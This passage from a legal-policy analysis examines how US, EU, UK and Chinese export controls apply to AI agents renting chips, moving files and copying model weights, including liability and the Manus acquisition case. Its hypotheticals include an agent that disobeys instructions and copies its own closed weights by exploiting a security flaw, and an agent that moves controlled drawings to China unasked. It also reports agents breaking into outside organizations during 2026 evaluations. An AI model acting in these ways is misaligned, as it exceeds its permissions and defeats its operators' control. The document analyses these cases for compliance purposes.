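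BIS also assumed that each company would open only 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, which looks low for a popular self-service provider. With 100,000 such accounts, BIS's other assumptions put the cost at $3.9 million a year for one company. If agents make it normal for a firm to open accounts at dozens of providers, the total cost could rise quickly, and most of the work would repeat checks already done elsewhere. Avoiding much of that repetition is another argument for a reusable credential.

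The records raise privacy concerns because a list of when and from where a foreign customer managed its servers can reveal working hours, business partners and travel. Commenters wanted the rules to be consistent with European and Californian privacy law. BIS addressed some of these concerns by requiring providers to limit access to the records and by not asking for national identification numbers. Two years of payment details and access logs would still be an attractive target for thieves, including the foreign hackers the proposal was meant to stop.

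Credentials could reduce how much data providers hold. A provider often needs to know only one fact about a customer, such as whether its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. An identity service could sign a statement of that fact and keep the supporting documents. However, the identity service would then hold many firms' records and could see where their agents buy computing power, unless its designers took care to prevent this.

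Some early commenters expected foreign customers to move to cloud companies based abroad. The risk seems real for customers who mainly want cheap servers, because the checks give them a reason to leave and no benefit. The risk is smaller for customers who need the largest clusters of advanced American chips, because the November 2026 rule also applies to data centers outside the United States.

Smaller American providers have a different complaint, which is that they can't spread compliance staff over millions of customers as the largest companies can. BIS described the IaaS market as dominated by four large companies. To help smaller providers, BIS proposed letting resellers adopt their supplier's identification program, though this also ties them more closely to that supplier. Not all of industry rejected the goal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud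 companies, acknowledged the national security purpose of identifying customers.

Matching the check to the size of the order would answer many of these objections. When a business customer opens an account, the provider could verify its name and ask where its ultimate parent is based. It could ask detailed questions about owners and purposes only for large rentals. The question about the parent has to come early because even a small order can take a data center over the TPP threshold. It's also easy to ask, and most honest companies know the answer.

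### The logistics firm and its Chinese parent

If a Malaysian company owns the data center and its servers, the January 2024 proposal would not have applied to the agent's order. If a US company runs the data center directly, that company would have had to verify the logistics firm when the firm opened its account, but the agent could then have placed its order without a further check.

The proposal was meant to find the people behind an attack, so it would have had providers identify the individuals who owned or controlled a customer. It might have produced little of the information needed for the November 2026 chip rule, which depends on the nationality of a corporate group. If a customer had a Chinese parent in which nobody owned 25 percent, the provider might have recorded one senior executive and never written down where the parent had its headquarters.

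Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives a broader description of the companies covered by the November rule than other law firms do. It includes companies owned or controlled by individuals or entities in the restricted countries. A careful data center operator might therefore ask who controls a customer as well as where its ultimate parent is located. The table compares what different checks would show about the order for eight H100s, assuming that the customer answers truthfully and that a US company runs the data center.

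| Check | Firm with a Singaporean parent | Firm with a Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check in the January 2024 proposal | The firm and the individuals behind it | The same, but possibly not the parent's location |
| Training report in the January 2024 proposal | None expected, since the job plans routes | None expected, for the same reason |
| Compute threshold like Egan and Heim's | Too small to trigger a check | Too small to trigger a check |
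| Ownership question prompted by the November 2026 rule | Nothing to count toward 12 million TPP | 126,656 TPP to count toward the threshold |
| Delegated credential | Whether the firm allowed the order | The same, plus the parent's location if the credential includes it |

In the running example, a credential that listed only ordinary servers would have stopped the order or sent it to a manager for approval, whoever owned the firm. Because it was night, the agent would probably have had to use slower servers until someone arrived at the office.

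## Who is responsible when an agent places the order

If an agent's order goes through and turns out to have needed an export license, BIS has to find a person or company that should have applied for one. The EAR bind persons, not software, so an agent can't apply for a license, break the rules or pay a fine. The four candidates are the developer that wrote the agent framework, the operator that runs the agent (here the logistics firm in Singapore), the AI company that hosts the model, and the data center that rents out the chips.

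### Who made the contract?

Contract lawyers have already dealt with the related question of whether a firm must pay for chips that its agent ordered without anyone there knowing. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for US states, covers attribution and automated transactions. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the version in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The act treats an agent as a tool of the person who uses it, so the contract binds that person.

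The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts that electronic agents make, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. An operator that had forbidden the purchase could argue that the agent's action wasn't attributable to it. But a US court would probably make the operator pay, because the seller sees a valid access key and a working means of payment and can't see the operator's instructions.

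The contract is good evidence of who the customer was, but it doesn't settle who needed an export license. A firm can owe rent under a valid contract whether or not it or the data center needed a license for the rental.

### Liability without intent

Under section 4819 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, an honest mistake that violates export rules can lead to a fine but not to prison. A violation is a crime only if the person acted "willfully," which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The civil clause has no state-of-mind requirement, though the Commerce Department may consider the violator's culpability when it sets the amount of the penalty. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court read an earlier export statute as allowing civil penalties without proof of knowledge.

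BIS still has to prove whatever the rule requires. If certain drawings need a license for China, BIS only has to show that someone sent them there without one. But the November 2026 data center control applies only when a supplier knows about the restricted use, so BIS has to prove knowledge even in a civil case.

The maximum civil fine for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or $374,474, the figure listed in the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, whichever is greater. The dollar figure normally rises every year. It didn't in 2026 because the government shutdown left officials without the October 2025 price data they needed, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). The maximum criminal penalty for each violation is a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

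The maximum fine for one violation is more than 1,100 times the price of renting eight H100s for a day, which is about $334 at Vast.ai. An agent can also repeat a mistake quickly. If it sent 100 controlled files abroad and BIS counted each transfer as a separate violation, the maximum fine would exceed $37 million.

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which might hurt more than a fine. According to BIS's *Penalties*, the company then can't take part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and others can't take part in an export transaction with it. BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company. A data center that depends on American chips would have much more to fear from a denial than the logistics firm would.

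Section 764.2, in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, extends liability beyond the company that makes the transfer to anyone who causes, aids, permits or approves a prohibited act. It doesn't expressly require that these others intend the violation, so BIS could try to use it against a developer whose default settings sent files to the wrong country. But "aid" and "abet" usually describe people who mean to help, and it would be hard to argue that the seller of a general-purpose product causes every violation its customers commit.

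### Cases about automated systems

BIS does not appear to have published a case about an AI agent that made an export on its own. The nearest precedents involve ordinary software. In 2021, the German company SAP admitted that it and its partners had released US-origin software, including updates and patches, to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017. SAP paid over $8 million in a joint settlement with the Justice, Commerce and Treasury Departments, including about $3.3 million for BIS's case. SAP had reported the violations itself, and the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute.

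Many of these were downloads that no employee approved individually. That did not protect SAP, which had set up the system. Some of its senior executives had known for years that the system didn't block downloads from Iranian internet addresses. The case is a good precedent for holding an operator responsible for automatic transfers, but it's less helpful when an agent starts a transfer that nobody requested and its operator had no reason to expect.

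In 2019, Apple paid $466,912 to settle with the Treasury's sanctions office over a failure of automatic screening. Its software did not match "SIS DOO", the name in Apple's records, with "SIS d.o.o.", a Slovenian company on the sanctions list, so Apple kept selling the company's apps and sending it money. The sanctions office can impose civil penalties on a strict liability basis, according to the New York University blog Compliance & Enforcement. Apple's case wasn't brought under the EAR, but a firm whose agent screens sellers automatically could easily make the same mistake.

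BIS's larger recent cases are less relevant to automation. The chip design company Cadence received a $95 million penalty in July 2025 for sending design software and hardware to restricted Chinese parties, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) reports a $36 million settlement with Bosch, partly over automotive software. These cases confirm that BIS penalizes software exports heavily, but they concern sales to restricted customers, which raise different questions from an agent's unexpected transfer.

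Total civil and criminal penalties in BIS's cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that government training and outreach have slowed at the same time. That is a problem for companies that want to know how the rules apply to agents before BIS brings a case.

### If the firm orders chips in Malaysia

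Suppose the logistics firm tells its agent to rent the eight H100s in Malaysia. The firm knows about the order and chose the country, so its legal position should be the same as if an employee had placed it. If the firm's parent company is Singaporean, probably nobody needs a license for the rental, because the Malaysian license requirement is best read as applying to the handover of hardware.

An order for a tenant with a Chinese parent company might take the data center over the 12 million TPP threshold. According to WilmerHale, the duty to get authorization applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. That normally means the data center, not its tenant, though a tenant that controls a whole server might count as responsible for it.

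The firm could still get into trouble over what its agent tells the data center. Suppose the sign-up form asks where the firm's ultimate parent is based, and the agent enters "Singapore" because it has only seen the firm's own address. Section 764.2 forbids false statements to BIS in connection with a transfer, including those made indirectly through someone else, and it doesn't mention intent here either. If the data center passed the answer to BIS, the firm might be liable for a statement that no human wrote or read.

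### If the agent moves controlled files to China

Suppose the firm gives the agent access to its cloud storage and tells it to cut costs. The files include a customer's drawings of an aircraft part, which are US-origin technology that needs a license for China but not for Singapore. The agent finds a cheaper server in Shanghai and moves all the files there. Nobody at the firm had considered that the agent might send files to China, and it takes them a week to notice.

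This is probably a violation. Sending the drawings from Singapore to China is a reexport, and whether it requires a license depends on the drawings and the destination, regardless of what the firm knew. The firm is the natural reexporter because it held the files, gave the agent access and stood to save money. It's settled that a company can be civilly liable without intent. Treating an agent's unforeseen choice as the company's own act is an inference, but SAP's case makes it fairly strong. A criminal case would need a person who acted willfully, and no one seems to have done so here.

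The firm's best defense is the exclusion for end-to-end encrypted files, which doesn't apply if the firm deliberately stores them in Country Group D:5. The firm could say that no person chose China. BIS could reply that the firm authorized the agent to select servers, and the agent selected one in Shanghai. They would then be disputing whether "deliberately" refers only to the people at the firm or also to the software acting for them. The firm has a reasonable argument if the agent only stored encrypted backups and kept the key in Singapore. But if the agent opened the drawings on the Chinese server, they were no longer encrypted from end to end, and the exclusion wouldn't apply.

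The developer would be in a weaker position if its framework always picked the cheapest region and gave customers no way to exclude a country. Storing the drawings would violate section 764.2 only if the Chinese data center knew of the violation. BIS might struggle to collect a fine from the data center, but could add it to the Entity List.

### If closed weights end up abroad

Suppose, finally, that the firm tells its agent not to copy any software, but the agent exploits a flaw in the AI company's systems and copies its own model's closed weights to the rented chips in Malaysia. This would take a serious security failure, because a customer should never be able to reach the weights. It is conceivable, though, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside organizations during evaluations in 2026.

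If the weights are EAR99, there might be no export violation, because EAR99 items normally need no license for Malaysia. The AI company could still sue, and someone might have broken a computer crime law, but BIS would have little role.

The answer is harder if the AI company has received an is-informed letter that requires a license for every export of the model. The letter binds only the AI company, which didn't send the weights anywhere. If a burglar steals a controlled device from a warehouse and ships it abroad, most people would say the burglar exported it. BIS could argue that the AI company permitted the export, which is reasonable if the company's engineers had reported the flaw and nobody fixed it, but weak if nobody knew about it.

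The logistics firm never received the letter, so it may not have needed a license. BIS might accuse it of causing a violation by the AI company, but only if the AI company committed one. Nobody may have broken the license requirement, even though the weights left the country in the way the letter was meant to prevent. An entry on the control list would avoid this problem because it would apply to whoever exported the weights.

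It is also unclear whether an act the agent took against instructions counts as the firm's. US employers are often liable for harm that employees cause while doing their jobs, even if the employer had forbidden the conduct, but usually not when an employee is pursuing a private project. Stealing weights has nothing to do with planning shipping routes, which favors the firm. But the firm supplied the budget and the credentials, and making it liable would encourage it to use enforced limits instead of relying on instructions. I think the argument for liability is stronger for predictable failures than for a break-in that neither the firm nor the developer had reason to expect.

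The table gives each company's likely position, assuming none knew of a violation in advance. "Text" means the answer follows from the wording of the rules, and "inference" means BIS or a court could reasonably disagree.

| Company | Ordered chips in Malaysia | Drawings moved to China | Closed weights copied to Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework developer | No license duty (inference) | No breach, unless its defaults caused the transfer (inference) | No breach (inference) |
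| Logistics firm, as operator | No license duty, but must not mislead BIS (inference; text) | Civil breach (inference) | No breach if EAR99; unclear under a letter (inference) |
| AI company, as model host | No license duty for the rental (inference) | No breach (inference) | No breach if EAR99; possible breach under a letter (inference) |
| Data center | License if it knowingly provides access above the threshold (text) | No breach without knowledge (text) | No breach without knowledge (text) |

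If the data center learns that a violation involving the weights has occurred and keeps hosting them, it could commit its own violation under section 764.2. The section also forbids disposing of them with that knowledge, so it would be prudent to ask BIS before deleting anything.

### Can logs and test results prove knowledge?

An agent's log may record every server it used and the country each one was in. This could help BIS show that the firm had knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability. If a manager receives an alert about a transfer to China and ignores it, BIS has good evidence of conscious disregard. If the firm turns off logging to avoid learning about such transfers, that looks like willful avoidance.

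The case is harder when nobody has read the log. BIS can infer knowledge from disregard of facts "known to a person", but it's odd to say that a firm knows every line in a file of several million. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a "reasonable person" standard that would have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not" and removed the words "known to the person". The current definition still has the high-probability test and almost the same phrase about known facts, which suggests that carelessness alone isn't enough. But if a firm lets an agent spend money for months without ever checking the records, BIS could argue that the firm chose not to know.

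A developer's test results raise a different problem because they describe a general tendency rather than a particular transaction. Suppose an agent moves files to a country that its instructions excluded in one of every thousand test runs. If the same rate applies to real jobs and the jobs are independent, a customer that runs 2,000 jobs a year has about an 86 percent chance of at least one such transfer, so the developer can hardly claim that it thought one was unlikely.

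However, the developer may not know which customers have controlled files or which countries they have excluded, and most of the transfers would need no license. Section 764.2 refers to knowledge of a violation in connection with an item, so a general expectation that some customer will commit a violation probably isn't enough. The case would be closer if the developer sold the agent specifically for handling controlled drawings, or if a customer had already reported such a transfer.

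Using test results this way would also give developers a reason to test less, or to write less down. BIS could answer that refusing to test after a warning sign is willful avoidance, but BIS also wants developers to find problems before there is a warning sign. It would be better to treat testing and prompt disclosure as reasons for a lower penalty. Customers who receive the developer's results can set tighter limits, though they would also find it harder to claim later that the agent's behavior surprised them.

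In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract case about automatic cryptocurrency trades at roughly 250 times the market price, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when software makes the trade. The court looked at what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the software until it made the trades. But that software always gave the same output for the same input, and the programmer worked for the trading firm. An agent's behavior is harder to predict, and usually one company develops the agent and another operates it. The case supports looking at what people knew, but it doesn't establish whose knowledge counts when several companies supply parts of an agent.

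### What a compliance program can do

The most useful precaution is to limit the countries where an agent can rent chips or store files, through permissions that the cloud company enforces. The limits should cover storage because the drawings could reach Shanghai without the agent renting a GPU. The firm should also keep controlled files where a general-purpose agent can't open them.

The firm should screen a seller before the agent pays, because a payment in digital currency can be hard to reverse. Apple's case shows why screening software has to match names despite differences in capitals and punctuation. The firm also has to repeat the screening. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology* describes how the Texas company Plexon sold eight brain-recording systems, worth about $180,000, to a Chinese military medical academy. The academy had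 joined the Entity List in December 2021, and the exports began two months later. An agent with a saved list of approved sellers could likewise buy from one that has since been added to the Entity List.

Plexon's penalty was $1.7 million, more than nine times the value of the goods. BIS suspended it on condition that the company complete an outside audit and commit no further violations for five years. Even a small exporter can therefore save money by checking each transaction, though a person can't sensibly check every order from an agent that places hundreds a day. Managers who have to approve every purchase of ordinary storage will soon approve everything without reading it, so human approval is more useful for advanced chips, new countries and files marked as controlled.

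The records should show the operator's instructions, the permissions in force, the model version, the seller's answers and who approved the order. They could help the firm prove that it had forbidden a transfer, but could also show that it ignored a warning. The EAR generally require parties to keep export records for five years, and failing to keep required records is itself a violation.

A firm that decides to disclose a significant violation normally has 180 days after its first notice to send BIS a full account. Someone has to read the logs and take the matter to senior management, because under BIS's rules a disclosure counts only if senior management knew about it and authorized it. If an agent automatically emailed BIS about its own mistake, that email alone would not count as a disclosure by the firm.

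## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and China treat the same software

The logistics firm's agent runs on American software, an American model and American-designed chips, so US law matters at every layer. A company in Berlin, London or Shenzhen that supplied the same things would start with its own government's rules. The European and British rules resemble the American ones but define an export differently. China has separate systems for export controls, technology transfers and foreign investment. In 2026 it used its foreign investment system to undo the sale of a company that makes a general-purpose agent.

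### The common source of the lists

The American, European and British control lists look alike because much of their text comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that agreed the control on intrusion tools. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They adopt common entries by consensus, and each member then writes them into its own law. The entry for software that controls intrusion software is therefore numbered 4D004 in all three lists.

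Any member can also block a new entry, because decisions require consensus. According to Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The members can still agree to relax old controls, and in the latest round they raised several thresholds for industrial lasers and batteries.

National Law Review's *EU export control list update* describes how the EU adds controls despite the vetoes. The member states accept new controls as commitments outside the group's consensus, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, adds them to the EU list as a "500 series". The first entries appeared in November 2025. A second batch took effect on 20 November 2026, about seven months after the member states notified the Commission of it on 15 April.

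If each government wrote its own control-list entry for AI agents, a software company would have to classify the same program several times, and a determined buyer could look for the country with the weakest rule.

### The framework in the European Union

Suppose a vendor in Berlin sells the framework to the logistics firm as a download. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses, including software and technology. As in the United States, this broad definition doesn't create a license requirement by itself. An exporter needs a license, which the EU calls an authorization, for anything listed in Annex I and sometimes for unlisted items. National authorities issue the licenses, so the vendor would apply to the German government.

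Encryption is again the most likely reason for the framework to be on the list, but two notes in Annex I contain exemptions that could apply. The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain, meaning software whose owner has put no restrictions on further distribution apart from copyright. It also exempts software that anyone can buy at retail, including online, and install without much help. The retail exemption doesn't cover encryption products, but a separate Cryptography Note exempts mass-market encryption on similar conditions.

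The EU list therefore does not cover an open-source framework, or the closed framework if the vendor sells it online to the general public. The American mass-market rule has much the same practical effect on a sale to Singapore, although it leaves the program in a listed class, 5D992.c.

Unlisted software can still need a license under the EU's catch-all controls. Article 4 requires one if the authorities tell an exporter that an item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, for missiles that deliver them, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a license. Under the EAR, an exporter that knows of a forbidden use usually needs a license without any such decision.

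Article 4 also defines military uses narrowly, mainly as incorporating an item into listed military goods or using production and test equipment to make such goods. Planning supply routes for an army with an agent probably fits neither category.

Article 5 covers cyber-surveillance items, which are "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a license if the authorities tell it that the item may be meant for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the exporter's own checks show that the item is meant for either use, it must notify the authorities. According to the regulation's preamble, products for billing, marketing or network security generally don't raise these concerns.

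An agent built for a police force to read people's phones without their knowledge would fit this definition, but the shipping framework would not, even if a foreign interior ministry bought it and told it to compile files on dissidents. The vendor's knowledge of the plan wouldn't turn a general product into a cyber-surveillance item, and repression isn't one of the uses listed in Article 4. This is a serious weakness, because a catch-all is meant to cover harmful uses of products that no list describes.

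A member state could respond by adding such a product to its national control list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that other member states can then require licenses for the same items. Listing could work for agents marketed to foreign security services, but it would be a clumsy way to deal with one bad customer of an ordinary product.

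### Weights, hosted models and chips in the European Union

The EU defines export to include sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside its customs territory, or "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people or companies there. If an AI company in Paris copied its weights to a data center in Singapore, it would be exporting them. It probably wouldn't need a license, because no entry in Annex I appears to cover the weights of general AI models. Recent additions to the annex concern chips, quantum computers, industrial equipment and similar items.

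Whether hosted access counts as an export is harder to determine. A customer in Singapore who uses a model on a server in Paris never receives a copy, but one could argue that the AI company has made the model available. The better reading is probably that the customer must be able to obtain the software or technology, since the EU definition of export refers to making these available and doesn't mention letting someone use them. The preamble calls for general licenses or harmonized interpretations for transmissions to a cloud but doesn't settle what counts as such a transmission.

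This question matters little while the model is unlisted. But if the EU added model weights to Annex I, the answer could determine whether a European AI company needed authorization for all its foreign customers.

The EU also controls technical assistance, which includes advice, training and "any other technical service", even when delivered electronically. A provider needs a license if the authorities have told it that assistance with a listed item may serve one of the uses in Article 4. A provider that knows of such a use must notify the authorities.

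If a French company's hosted agent helps a foreign missile program operate a listed machine tool, the company might be providing technical assistance, whether or not the model itself counts as an item. Controlling harmful answers as technical assistance is more natural than treating every use of a model as an export. But the regulation was written for human advisers, and it is unclear whether a company provides assistance when its model answers a question that no employee has seen.

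A similar problem arises when an agent sends files abroad. For electronic transfers, the exporter is the person or company that "decides to transmit" the software or technology. If a Berlin firm's agent moved controlled drawings to a server in Shanghai without being asked, the firm could argue from this wording that it never decided to send them. A court might well answer that the firm decided when it let the agent choose the server.

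The EU list covers the chips in the running example because it includes integrated circuits with a TPP of at least 6,000, and an H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Since 20 November 2026, it has also covered data-center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's relevant logic dies. A data-center chip with a TPP of 3,000 needs a license if that area is 500 square millimeters, which gives a density of 6, but falls outside this control if the area is 600, which gives a density of 5.

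A general authorization called EU001 covers many exports to close partners such as Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not to Singapore or Malaysia. A German distributor would therefore need a license to ship eight H100s to the Malaysian data center.

Once the chips are in Malaysia, EU export law does little to restrict who rents them. The EU regulation defines a re-export as the departure of foreign goods from the EU, while the American term covers a later shipment from one foreign country to another. A Chinese-owned firm could also rent chips in Frankfurt without an EU export license, because the chips stay in the EU. The data center's operator would still have to consider the American rule, which would count that firm's access toward the 12 million TPP threshold.

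The Commission is evaluating the EU regulation, including Article 5. Its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026. The Commission does not appear to have proposed export licenses for model weights or remote access to chips. The EU's AI Act puts duties on model providers, but these are not export controls.

### The United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the EU's dual-use rules in its own law and has since amended them separately. The UK government's *UK Strategic Control Lists* (2025) combines the resulting entries with purely British ones. The UK rules still include the notes that release public-domain and mass-market software from control, so a London vendor could normally sell the framework to the logistics firm without a license.

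British controls on technology depend on where people are, not on their nationality. According to the UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021), a company can generally share controlled technology with a foreign engineer in London without a license. But if a British employee opens a file containing the same technology on a business trip to Singapore, the company needs a license, even if it sends the file encrypted.

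The location of the server doesn't matter. The guidance gives the example of a company that stores naval gun designs abroad but needs no license because only employees in the UK can open them. By the same reasoning, if the logistics firm in the earlier example were in London and its agent moved the aircraft drawings to Shanghai, the firm might not need a British license, provided that only people in the UK could open the drawings.

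This might be true even if an agent worked on the drawings in Shanghai, because the guidance depends on who the intended recipient is, and an agent is neither a person nor a company. The London firm would still have to protect the drawings from unintended access, which could be difficult on a Chinese company's server. Under US rules, opening the files in Shanghai would end the protection for encrypted storage.

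In an example from the same guidance that resembles a hosted model, a company offers controlled software for designing flight control systems as a service on its internal network. Users don't need a license to use the software, but receiving the resulting data abroad may require one if the data contain controlled technology. Global Sanctions gives a similar summary of the British position, saying that software as a service is generally not treated as an export if no executable software is transferred.

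This example is close to BIS's 2014 opinion on online stores, but shows more clearly that a program's results can be controlled even when its use isn't. A London AI company could probably let the logistics firm use its model, but answers containing production details for a listed product could be controlled. The example is a limited guide to AI agents because it dates from 2021 and involves a company's own network.

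The guidance also makes the owner of controlled technology, not the cloud provider, responsible for compliance. That works for a customer's stored drawings, but it is less clear who owns controlled information that a model generates for the first time.

Unlisted software and weights are still subject to end-use controls. *Export controls*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, warns exporters not to send items that they suspect, or have been told, might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Suspicion is a lower standard than awareness, which the EU requires, though EU member states may adopt the lower standard too.

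The position on chips is less certain. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* reported that the UK planned to follow the EU's new 500 series with controls of its own. A British exporter of H100s would probably need a license to ship them to Malaysia and should check the current list first. If the chips are already in Malaysia, renting them out is not an export from the UK.

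### China's export law and technology catalogue

China's Export Control Law, which took effect on 1 December 2020, covers dual-use, military and nuclear items. The authorities can also require licenses for unlisted items that threaten national security. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) defines dual-use items as goods, technologies or services with civil and military uses. Because this definition includes services, China could control access to a hosted model without first classifying the model as software or technology.

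The law can also affect companies outside China. In July 2026, the Commerce Ministry banned exports of dual-use items to 14 EU entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, in response to EU sanctions on Chinese companies. Overseas organizations also may not provide these entities with dual-use items that originate in China. The operator of a Malaysian data center with Chinese servers that counted as dual-use items would have to determine whether renting them to Rheinmetall amounted to providing them.

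A separate catalogue lists technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a license. Under China's technology trade rules, a sale, an investment or technical cooperation can count as an export. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added several AI entries to the catalogue's list of technologies that need a license. They include technology for personalized recommendations and for "AI interactive interfaces", such as speech recognition and the understanding of interactions.

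The entry on interactive interfaces most closely matches an agent framework, which takes a request in ordinary language and turns it into actions. The entry could cover the framework's source code and design documents if read broadly. A compiled copy is more like a finished product than a transfer of technology, so a vendor in Shenzhen could probably sell one to the logistics firm without a technology export license. Mass-market encryption shouldn't change this, because China's Cryptography Law exempts consumer products from export controls on commercial encryption.

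The catalogue is even less clear about model weights. Weights can give the recipient a model's ability to understand requests, but they don't describe how to build an interface. Chinese companies regularly publish weights for anyone to download, as Alibaba does with its Qwen models. This suggests that the authorities don't generally require a license for publication, but it is weaker evidence about whether they require one for the private sale of a closed model to a foreign rival.

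### The Manus case

Manus is a general-purpose agent that can book a trip, sort job applications or analyze a market from a simple instruction. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in Beijing in 2022 and launched the agent in March 2025. Later that year, the company moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore and stopped offering its services in China. On 29 December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus. Reuters reported a price of about $2 billion.

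China's Commerce Ministry announced a review of Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus on 8 January 2026. Caixin's *China to Review Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026) reported that the ministry would look at compliance with rules on export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment. According to the Financial Times, as cited in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, officials were asking whether moving staff and technology to Singapore and then selling the company to Meta had required an export license.

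In March, the authorities called two of the founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). Meta said the deal met all legal requirements.

OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that on 27 April a different body, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the foreign acquisition in a one-line statement and required the parties to withdraw. The commission is China's main planning agency, and its office for security reviews of foreign investment made the decision. According to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante*, the agency gave no other public explanation.

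By then, much of the deal was complete. The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover* reported that Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, investors had received their money, and Meta had integrated much of Manus's technology into its own systems. The founders were considering raising about $1 billion from outside investors to buy the company back, perhaps through a Chinese joint venture.

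Manus announced on 11 August that it would separate from Meta and delete some user data (AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). It formally resumed independent operations on 1 September, with its founders still in charge (Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*). Weeks later, it released Manus 2.0 for overseas users and started hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market (Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*). It isn't publicly known how Meta separated the technology it had already integrated.

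### Is Manus a precedent for controlling agent software?

Some evidence suggests that the Chinese government treated the agent itself as sensitive technology. The Commerce Ministry named export controls first when it announced its review, and the reported question about a license concerned technology as well as staff. China's investment rules also let officials review foreign purchases of companies with important information technology. The agent Manus made very likely played some part in the decision.

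But the planning agency ended the deal with a decision about ownership, prohibiting the acquisition. It did not announce that Manus had exported controlled technology, that an entry in the catalogue covered its software, or that its customers needed licensed access. The Commerce Ministry does not appear to have published a conclusion on the export question. Manus has also continued to offer its agent to foreign users, which would be odd if the government regarded any foreign use of the software as a forbidden export.

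The case is therefore a strong warning to foreign companies that want to buy an AI company founded in China, even after it moves abroad. It is weaker evidence about a Chinese company that moves its engineers and source code to Singapore without selling itself. Officials reportedly considered whether such a move needed a license, but the public doesn't know what they decided. The case provides almost no evidence that a company needs a license merely to sell its agent to customers in Singapore.

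The travel restrictions on the founders don't settle the matter either. Their purpose may have been to keep know-how in the country or to make the founders cooperate in unwinding the deal. Restricting a founder's travel is different from classifying software, though controls on people can be important for an agent company because its engineers can often rebuild a framework from memory.

If engineers on Manus's new team in China write code for the overseas product, sending that code to Singapore could be a technology export. A public license decision about it would show much more about how China treats agents than the April ruling did.

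### The four systems compared

The table assumes that the supplier is in the jurisdiction named at the top of each column, that the logistics firm has a Singaporean parent, and that the framework and the weights are both closed, although the framework is available online to anyone. The table leaves out sanctions, forbidden end uses and orders to individual companies. "High" certainty means that the answer follows fairly directly from the rules or official guidance, "medium" that it is a reasonable inference, and "low" that the authorities could easily disagree.

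| Layer | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework downloaded in Singapore | No: mass-market rule, 5D992.c (medium) | No: Cryptography Note, Annex I (medium) | No: Cryptography Note, UK list (medium) | Probably not: technology catalogue (low) |
| Closed weights copied to Singapore | Probably not: EAR99 (medium) | Probably not: no clear Annex I entry (medium) | Probably not: no clear entry on the UK list (medium) | Unclear: technology catalogue (low) |
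| Hosted model used from Singapore | No: BIS advisory opinions (medium) | Probably not: export definition, Article 2 (medium) | No: 2021 guidance on technology transfers (medium) | Probably not: Export Control Law, which includes services (low) |
| H100s shipped to a Malaysian-owned data center | Yes: November 2026 rule (high) | Yes: Annex I, 500 series (high) | Probably: planned counterpart to the 500 series (low) | Unclear: Export Control Law's dual-use list (low) |
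| Eight H100s rented in Malaysia | Probably not: section 744.24 and the Malaysia control (medium) | No: no export from the EU, Article 2 (high) | No: no transfer from the UK, Export Control Order 2008 (high) | Probably not: no export from China, Export Control Law (medium) |

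## Licenses to release or operate an AI agent

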